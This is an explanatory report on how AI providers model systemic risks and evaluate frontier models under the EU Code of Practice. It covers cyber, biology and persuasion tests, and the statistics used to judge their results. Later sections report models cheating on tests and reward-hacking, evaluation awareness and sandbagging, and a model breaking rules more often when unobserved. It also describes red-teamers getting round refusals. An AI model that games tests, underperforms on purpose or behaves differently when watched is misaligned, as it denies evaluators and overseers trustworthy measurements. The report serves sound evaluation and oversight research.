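STPA produces a list of requirements that a provider can check. One requirement in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities. If the model's capabilities come to exceed them, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This is hard because it requires knowing the model's actual capabilities. STPA does not produce probabilities, so the provider needs another method for the estimate the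 Code requires.

One option is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that feed into it. It can show one cause affecting several steps, but the standard kind cannot contain loops. Jackson and colleagues consider this a serious limitation when attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other. Agent-based modelling can represent such loops because it simulates many actors who respond to one another. However, its results depend on the analyst's assumptions about how people and AI systems behave, and for loss of control there is little experience to base them on.

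### Harms that build up

Manipulation and concentration of power can cause harm without any single event that could serve as the top event of a fault tree. Touzet and colleagues present a fault tree whose top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. This gives the analyst a specific event to analyse, but it leaves out a slow loss of trust between elections, or a change in opinion that no campaign planned.

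The published methods offer little help with diffuse harms that build up over time. SaferAI intends its method to cover harmful manipulation but does not claim that it works for diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts that concentrated on cyberattacks, weapons and parts of loss of control. Wisakanto and colleagues propose adding "propagation operators" to a pathway to describe how a harm grows or changes as it spreads. One of these operators is accumulation, so a scenario can include slow growth, but the analyst still has to find out how fast the harm grows.

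For risks that build up gradually, a scenario could follow a quantity over time. Suppose more and more public offices use one company's model to draft their decisions. The harm may not occur on any particular day, but an analyst can track the share of decisions drafted this way, how often officials change the drafts, and how long an office would need to switch to another supplier. The scenario would specify in advance the level at which switching becomes impractical. People will disagree about where that level lies, but they can at least base the discussion on something measurable.

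### How many scenarios are enough

The Code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail. It also requires "state-of-the-art" modelling methods, which it defines as going beyond best practice, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what those methods are. They also find no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient.

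Any set of scenarios leaves something out, so adding up the risk across them tends to give a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe, which is usually what a provider wants to establish.

A provider could keep adding scenarios until several in a row reveal no new step to test or safeguard to check. As with the list of risks, it should also record which scenarios it rejected and why. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) calls for developers to document their methods, the experts involved and the list of scenarios. The Code requires the Model Report to describe the modelling results but, again, does not expressly require it to cover what the provider rejected.

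A provider can also check a risk model by building others of the same risk with different assumptions. Jackson and colleagues consider it a good sign if the models rank the same safeguards in the same order, even if their damage estimates differ widely. If the rankings differ, the provider learns which assumption matters most.

Providers have some incentive to write few scenarios, or vague ones. Under the Code, a provider can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if, among other conditions, it foresees no materially different scenario. It then need not give outside evaluators the access that the Code otherwise requires for monitoring the risk after release. A scenario as vague as "criminals misuse the model" will fit almost any later model, so nothing will look materially different.

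Providers' published frameworks mostly skip this stage. Murray and colleagues describe them as setting thresholds for capabilities, assigning safeguards to each threshold and testing whether a model has crossed one. Touzet and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also referred to safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. But a safety case is meant to prove a claim, so its writers need not explore every way harm could occur. Public examples of scenarios tended to cover one type of risk and usually did not trace it all the way to the harm.

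The same gap appears in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies from an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR says the template is not its recommendation, nor what it considers state of the art. One version sets a cyber threshold at a 50% success rate on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A provider could measure that fairly precisely and still not know whether a model that crosses the threshold would help anyone break into a hospital's computer systems.

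## What model evaluations measure

Once a provider has written its risk scenarios, such as the attack on a hospital, it knows which abilities and behaviours to look for in its model. Measure 3.2 of the Code requires the provider to evaluate the model for each systemic risk it has identified. Samwald and colleagues list suitable methods, including question sets, automated tasks, simulations, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people. They also mention substitute tests for dangers whose details are classified, and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait to study it. The provider may choose any of these methods that suit the model and the risk.

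Evaluation methods differ in how closely their results relate to actual harm. A provider can run a question-and-answer test overnight, but inferring harm from the score, such as damage to a hospital, requires many assumptions. A trial with volunteers requires fewer assumptions, but it takes months and tests only a small part of the scenario.

### Question sets

Testers give the model a fixed list of questions, mark its answers against a key and report the percentage it got right. Writing good questions takes experts some time, but after that the test is cheap enough to repeat on every new version of the model.

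A high score shows that the model can supply the knowledge, but not that anyone could use it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models already outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. But experts write these questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

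A low score can be more informative than a high one. If testers have tried hard to get the model's best performance and it still can't answer basic questions about a weapon, it probably can't guide a beginner through building one. Question sets are therefore most useful for quickly ruling out models that are unlikely to provide such help.

Other question sets measure whether the model refuses. One, AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, contains prompts meant to draw out dangerous or illegal answers in 12 hazard categories. Part of the set is secret so that developers can't train their models to pass it. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, reports that many models fail on more than 10% of the prompts. This figure describes the models' responses to those wordings, and a determined user will try others.

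Testers need to measure a model's knowledge separately from its refusals. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents would score zero on a knowledge test, even if it could answer them all correctly once someone got around the refusals. Under the Code, evaluation teams should therefore have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

### Automated tasks

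In an automated task, the model attempts something and a program checks whether it succeeded. The usual form in cybersecurity is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a small target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The British government's AI Security Institute has 96 cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks a technically minded beginner could solve to tasks that require more than ten years' experience. The result is a success rate at each level. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of the expert tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

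The institute also converts these results into the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes human experts. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the length was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per task. This measure is easier to interpret than a percentage, but it is valid only for tasks similar to those in the set, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete some that people find hard.

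The method stops working when models can reliably solve its longest tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt. Each would take an expert about eight hours or more. The institute could no longer measure how far the model's abilities extended beyond these tasks, and without the token limit it could not calculate a time for the latest models at all.

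Running the tasks costs little. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports costs of $0.28 to $15.17 per task for four models, on tasks they solved every time. Building the tasks and paying experts to attempt them probably costs far more.

Success in an evaluation shows that the model can solve a particular kind of problem when someone gives it that problem. For the hospital scenario, the provider would also need to know whether the model can find the problem in a large network, and what it does after finding it.

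### Simulated environments

To test whether a model can combine such skills, the institute built a simulated company network with about 20 computers in four sections. An attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone. Testers count how many steps it completes and how often it finishes all 32.

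In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported 2 completed runs out of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the institute reported 3 out of 10 in its May figures. By then the institute had also tested a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Ten runs leave a wide margin of error, but a provider can hardly assume that results for one version of a model hold for the next.

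In July the institute published results for models that anyone can download. The best of them, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The step count doesn't show why it stalled. The model may have lacked a hacking skill that the next step required or been unable to keep a long plan going.

The institute used up to 100 million tokens per run, which cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At that price, an attacker could afford to try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 97% (1 − 0.7^10).

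On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert somebody. The simulation has no active defenders, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them. This is relevant to the third step of the hospital attack, once the group is inside the network. It gives no information about how the group got in, and little about a hospital whose staff watch for intruders. The institute is now building simulations with active defences, partly because undefended ones will soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

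Testers can also use simulations to measure propensity, which is what a model tends to do without being asked. For example, they could give it a routine job on a simulated network and count the runs in which it attacks a computer outside its assignment.

If testers count only completed attacks, a higher rate may mean that a model is more willing to attack, more skilled, or both. It helps to look at willingness and skill separately. Vanschoren cites OpenDeception, a benchmark with scenarios such as telecommunications fraud and product promotion, in which models showed high rates of both deceptive intention and successful deception. The rate also depends on the situations testers choose, and it will be higher than in everyday use if those situations encourage misbehaviour. To estimate how often the model would misbehave in everyday use, a provider would also need to know how often such situations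 arise.

### Red-teaming

Fixed tests can miss harmful behaviour their designers did not foresee, and Vanschoren notes that expert adversaries may be able to get around them. Red-teamers start with a goal, such as getting a chatbot to help lock a hospital's files despite its safeguards, and change their approach each time the model refuses. They may reword the request, split it into innocent-looking parts, or retrain the model if they have a copy. The Code calls for more thorough testing of a safeguard, including under such attacks, the more a provider relies on it when deciding that a risk is acceptable.

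The results of a safeguard test may include the number of successful attacks, the share of attempts that succeeded, and the hours of skilled work needed to find the first successful attack. Counting only one attempt per request can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, the testers tried again a few times until it complied.

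Red-teaming mainly takes skilled people's time, and the result depends a lot on who they are. A successful attack proves that a model's safeguards can be bypassed, but a team that fails may have missed a way through in the time it had, so the hours spent are worth reporting. If specialists needed three weeks, a hobbyist working alone would probably need longer, although only one person has to find a method and post it online for others to use it.

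Red-teaming is closer to real misuse than a fixed test is, because a person is actively trying to defeat the safeguards. But testers usually stop once they have the harmful answer, which does not show whether an attacker could do anything with it. The most direct way to find out is to give people the model and observe what they can do with its help.

### A trial with beginners in a biology laboratory

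Hong and colleagues did this for laboratory biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous.

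The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone had first received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers set goals, such as keeping human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth, but gave no instructions for reaching them. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

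The researchers specified in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), as did 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

A gap this large between the two success rates could easily have arisen by chance even if AI made no difference, but that doesn't show that AI had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between them runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it.

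The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people succeeded than they expected. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the AI group would have had about nine or ten completions, compared with five in the internet group. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect.

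Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any improvement was 85.5%.

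The pooled estimate deserves less weight than a result planned in advance, because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing that completion rates were low. Still, it is more informative than the headline comparison. It suggests that AI probably helped these beginners a little and probably did not help them enormously. Whether that is reassuring depends on the provider's standard. If the provider had decided beforehand that doubling beginners' success would be unacceptable, this trial could not have shown that the models were acceptable, because the interval includes values above two.

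Models that did very well on written tests were therefore of limited help in the lab, and the participants' records suggest some reasons. For the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

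Some of these obstacles may be smaller with newer models. A better model, or one connected to specialised software, could avoid mistakes such as wrong DNA sequences. People are also getting more practice at using AI. The participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and everything else they used was older. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. But the trial may overstate the danger in one respect, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

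A provider can't repeat a trial like this for every release. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and the laboratory sessions alone took 39. By the time the results are available, newer models will usually have replaced the ones tested. The trial may remain useful for longer as evidence of how far written tests can mislead, which would help providers interpret later models' scores.

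### Persuasion

Trials are easier to run when the harm happens in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the AI Security Institute. They compared AI with skilled human persuaders, which doesn't directly measure uplift. Measuring uplift would require comparing persuaders with and without AI.

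In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with either an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

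Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points more than the unrelated chat did. The best performers from an online persuasion tournament moved them by 7.2 points, and elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, moved them by 8.3. The AI models outperformed the debaters by 4.6 points. The debaters then practiced for eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, but the AI still outperformed them by 4.1 points.

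When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and no longer outperformed the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. This suggests that providers worried about manipulation have reason to test safeguards, such as shorter answers on political topics, and to measure accuracy.

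The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers came from a firm that had collected for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

Effects measured immediately can be larger than those that last. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They also could not detect the effect on donations after about four and a half months.

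The study therefore gives fairly good evidence of a capability that the Code lists as a source of harmful manipulation, but weaker evidence about manipulation itself. The participants had chosen to take part in paid surveys, and the persuaders argued for ordinary policies and a well-known charity. A real campaign would first have to get people to talk to a chatbot for 14 minutes, and the researchers note that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. Such studies also need many participants and well-paid opponents, such as the fundraisers in this one, who received £140 an hour.

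### Which risks have usable benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard test that different developers can run in the same way, so outsiders can compare the results. Vanschoren reviewed the benchmarks for the Code's four specified risks in an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. He found they were at very different stages of development.

| Specified risk | Vanschoren's assessment in 2025 | Example | What a high score leaves open |
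|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Quite mature | CyberSecEval, a set of cyber tests from Meta | Whether an attack would succeed against active defenders |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Several efforts under way | Tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons | Whether a person could carry out the physical work |
| Harmful manipulation | Early stage | MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to persuade another to hand over money | Whether people would respond as the other AI did |
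| Loss of control | Early stage | METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time | Whether the model would ever resist its operators |

The last two examples are quite far from the risks they are supposed to represent. An AI that gives in easily to another AI is a poor stand-in for a voter. A model that can work alone for a long time has one of the abilities it would need to escape control, but that ability also makes it useful for building software. A provider with good scores on both tests would have learned fairly little about either risk.

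Vanschoren's main proposal concerns the earlier decision of which models the EU should treat as posing systemic risk. He argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier may still behave dangerously. He therefore wants two triggers: tests of general capability, and safety benchmarks that show whether the model tends to produce specific harms.

To limit the cost, he would test in two tiers. Every general-purpose model would undergo inexpensive tests of general capability and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that fell below a set capability threshold and showed no warning signs would usually need no further safety benchmarks. The rest, and any model intended for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis, would undergo more demanding tests of particular risks.

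The second trigger would catch some models that the first misses. A moderately capable model that readily helps with fraud could do more damage than a more capable one that refuses. But the proposal has weaknesses. Vanschoren leaves it unclear whether a model must meet both triggers or just one, which could greatly change how many companies the rules cover. The first tier also relies on quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, the two areas where he considers tests least developed. And a developer could train a model to refuse the benchmark's prompts without removing the underlying ability, so a good result on the second trigger should not excuse a model that has met the first.

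The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so a harmful tendency in a model well behind the frontier may not qualify as a systemic risk, however worrying it is. The Commission can also designate models with equivalent impact, which gives it some scope to consider such tendencies, and Vanschoren presents safety benchmarks as one source of evidence for these decisions.

He expects fixed safety benchmarks to become obsolete as models improve and suggests updating them about every six months, with a group of experts adding new tests and retiring old ones. Even that may be too slow in cybersecurity, where Mythos Preview's completion rate on the 32-step attack doubled between the institute's April and May 2026 reports.

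## When an evaluation result can be trusted

The increase from 3 completed runs in 10 to 6 in 10 on the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack could be due entirely to chance. A provider that bases a decision on such figures needs to know how wrong they could be, and in which direction.

In Appendix 3.1 of the Code, Samwald and colleagues set three standards for the tests in a full assessment. Internal validity means the result is as accurate as scientifically possible within the test. External validity means the result is a fair guide to what the model does outside the test. Reproducibility means other people who use the same data, code and conditions get consistent results. A test can meet one standard and fail another. For example, a faulty marking program may give the same wrong mark every time, so the result is reproducible but not internally valid.

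### What ten runs can show

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10 runs, it goes from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in about one of every 40 sets of ten runs, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. For 6 successes in 10, the interval goes from about 26% to 88%, so the two intervals overlap heavily. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would divide nine successes in 20 runs at least this unevenly between them about 37% of the time.

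Extra runs narrow the interval. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval would span about 21% to 40%. At the $85 a run that the institute (AISI) paid for Claude Opus 4.6, 100 runs would cost $8,500, which is little for a company deciding whether to release a frontier model. AISI has also published a tool called optstop that keeps running a test until the result is precise enough.

Repeating the same few tasks can't show how the model would do on others. AISI bases its estimates for long cyber tasks on six tasks, and notes that a bigger sample could raise or lower the estimates. Even if the six were a random sample, Mythos Preview's perfect result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% on the rest.

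A similar calculation applies to safeguards. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This chance equals 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 refusals, the failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The table applies the rule to a model that handles a million requests a day of the kind the testers sent.

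| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | About 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | 1 |

The actual number of failures may be far lower than these upper limits, but the rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real requests. If the 1,000 requests are rewordings of 50 ideas, the evidence may be closer to what 50 trials would provide, and the limit rises to about 6%. The limit also doesn't hold once attackers share a wording that works. No team is likely to write three million varied test requests. For harms where a single failure would be serious, a provider therefore needs other evidence too, such as proof that a second safeguard catches what the first one misses.

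### Faulty questions

Running an evaluation more times does not help if it marks answers wrongly. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which models change real software and hidden tests check the result. Coding scores matter for systemic risk because OpenAI tracks coding ability in its safety framework. On the 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

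An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Since neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, the true figure could be higher.

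The faults can lower or raise scores. Some hidden tests reject correct solutions because they require details that aren't in the instructions, and some instructions are vague or misleading. Both faults lower scores. Other tests raise scores because they check so little that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers named insufficient testing as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%.

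If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so the best score of 80.3% must include at least ten percentage points from broken tasks. Some of these passes may come from lax tests or lucky guesses, and others may come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied existing solutions.

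OpenAI had itself recommended SWE-bench Pro only in February. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that it abandoned an older version because test material had increasingly entered models' training data. A provider that followed OpenAI's advice would have had to replace its main coding benchmark twice in about five months. Outsiders are less likely to notice such faults in a secret test of weapons knowledge, so it is worth paying experts to solve every task under the same conditions before the provider relies on the scores.

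### How to score a model that cheats

METR (2026) ran into a different problem when it tried to measure the time horizon, which is the length of software task (in skilled human time) that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

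| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Too low if the model could have done the task honestly |
| Leave it out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No data remain for several informative long tasks |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably | Too high if the model can't do the task honestly |

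The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test did little to support it.

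If a provider had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the limit under METR's usual scoring rule but exceed it under the other two. The provider therefore has to choose its scoring rule before it sees the results. It should also report the cheating separately, because a tendency to break the rules of a task is relevant to loss of control even when the model gains nothing from it.

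Where time allows, it is better to repair the test and run it again. Anthropic did this for one version of a web research test of Claude Opus 4.6, after finding that the model had reached 11 answers in ways the test's designers had not intended. Once the company had blocked the leaked material, the model still got 8 of the 11 right, so counting all 11 as failures or all as successes would have misstated its ability. The total score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%, because so few answers were affected.

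Cheating also distorts comparisons between models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that the testing company Gray Swan found cheating rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates come from a small set of scenarios and may not hold for other tests. But if the gap is close to that large, a ranking that ignores cheating will favour the models that cheat most.

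### Getting the same result twice

To repeat a test, other researchers need to know exactly how the first team ran it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, originally listed "a 1M token limit" in one section. Six days after publication, Anthropic corrected this to "an unlimited token budget". Anyone following the original text would have given the model less computing time than Anthropic did.

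The testing software and hardware can also change a score. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, describes reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4. CAIS found and fixed several faults in the testing software, and recorded its hardware because this may affect coding scores. But about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, so a successful reproduction shows only that OpenAI reported its score correctly.

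Publishing a test makes it easier to repeat, but also lets developers train on it, and some questions about weapons are too dangerous to publish. The Code therefore lets a provider show that its results can be reproduced by securely giving the AI Office enough of its test data, code and methods, or by having independent third parties repeat the work.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model can also fail a test because the testers gave it too little time, poor tools or badly worded instructions. This is called under-elicitation, and it can make a dangerous model look safe. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires providers to minimise it with state-of-the-art methods. Providers can vary the computing time, tools and instructions, or train the model further on the kind of task they are testing.

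At a minimum, testers must be able to get as much out of the model as the likely misusers in the risk scenario could. For the low-skilled group attacking a hospital, this might mean testing with a commercial chatbot, freely available hacking tools and a few thousand dollars' worth of computing time. For a foreign intelligence service, it would include further training of the model and a team of engineers. Testers must also use the model as customers are expected to, including with tools that the provider plans to add or knows people already use with similar models.

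*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider 75% for its justification on this point. The provider's framework linked the testers' effort to attackers' resources and listed suitable techniques, but did not specify the resources it assumed attackers had. Without that, an outsider can't tell whether the testers tried hard enough. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares company reports with Appendix 3.2 and includes more specific examples, such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in tests of weapons-related risks.

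The amount of computation a model is allowed to use can greatly change its result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task that the best models complete with 80% reliability. The estimate is about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for one that takes an hour, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished the 32-step attack with a limit of less than 30 million tokens.

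The limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra computing time. For models from the past year, the institute's trend line was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A limit high enough to test last year's model properly may therefore be too low for this year's.

On two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million brought gains of up to 59% and required no particular technical sophistication from the operator. Using more computing time takes money but not much skill, and it keeps getting cheaper, so a provider should not assume that low-skilled attackers will use only a little.

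Not every test responds this way. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They gave the models more tokens, summarised the models' earlier work when it became too long, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Typical token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
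|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

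The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the token budgets were already large. The institute reported a gain of about 25% on these tests when it compared 1 million tokens with 10 million. A single figure for the effect of more computing time is therefore not very useful. The institute recommends reporting the score at several budgets and treating it as a lower bound if it is still rising at the largest one.

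Extra computing time also helps more when models get feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when they did not. Extra computing time is therefore probably more useful for hacking than for laboratory work, because a hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, while somebody growing a virus may have to wait days. It also seems to help some kinds of security work more than others. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on an offensive cyber benchmark rose with the budget, but performance on a defensive one did not meaningfully improve.

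### When the model recognises the test

More computing time won't reveal an ability if the model is sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than it can. Sandbagging is harder to rule out if the model can detect that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that such evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run.

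The 2026 system cards report further increases in evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal states to judge whether awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. Anthropic found such influence in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi), also reports more signs of awareness than its predecessor showed. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing group Neo Research found evaluation awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

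These rates come from different methods, so comparing them across companies is not very informative. They also do not show how much the models' behaviour would have differed without the awareness. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The criticism is fair, because a provider needs both to correct a result, and the direction varies.

Knowing that its behaviour was being measured made Claude Fable 5.2 look better in a small outside test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The rate for Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, and the comparison used only one environment.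 But if the pattern holds more widely, ordinary tests could greatly understate how often the newer model breaks rules in use.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), two OpenAI researchers, found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

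The difference seems to come from the purpose the models inferred for the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they assumed it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they mistook a genuine warning for a trap. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose had large, opposite effects. This experiment is better evidence of cause than the comparison with real use, which matched cases only approximately.

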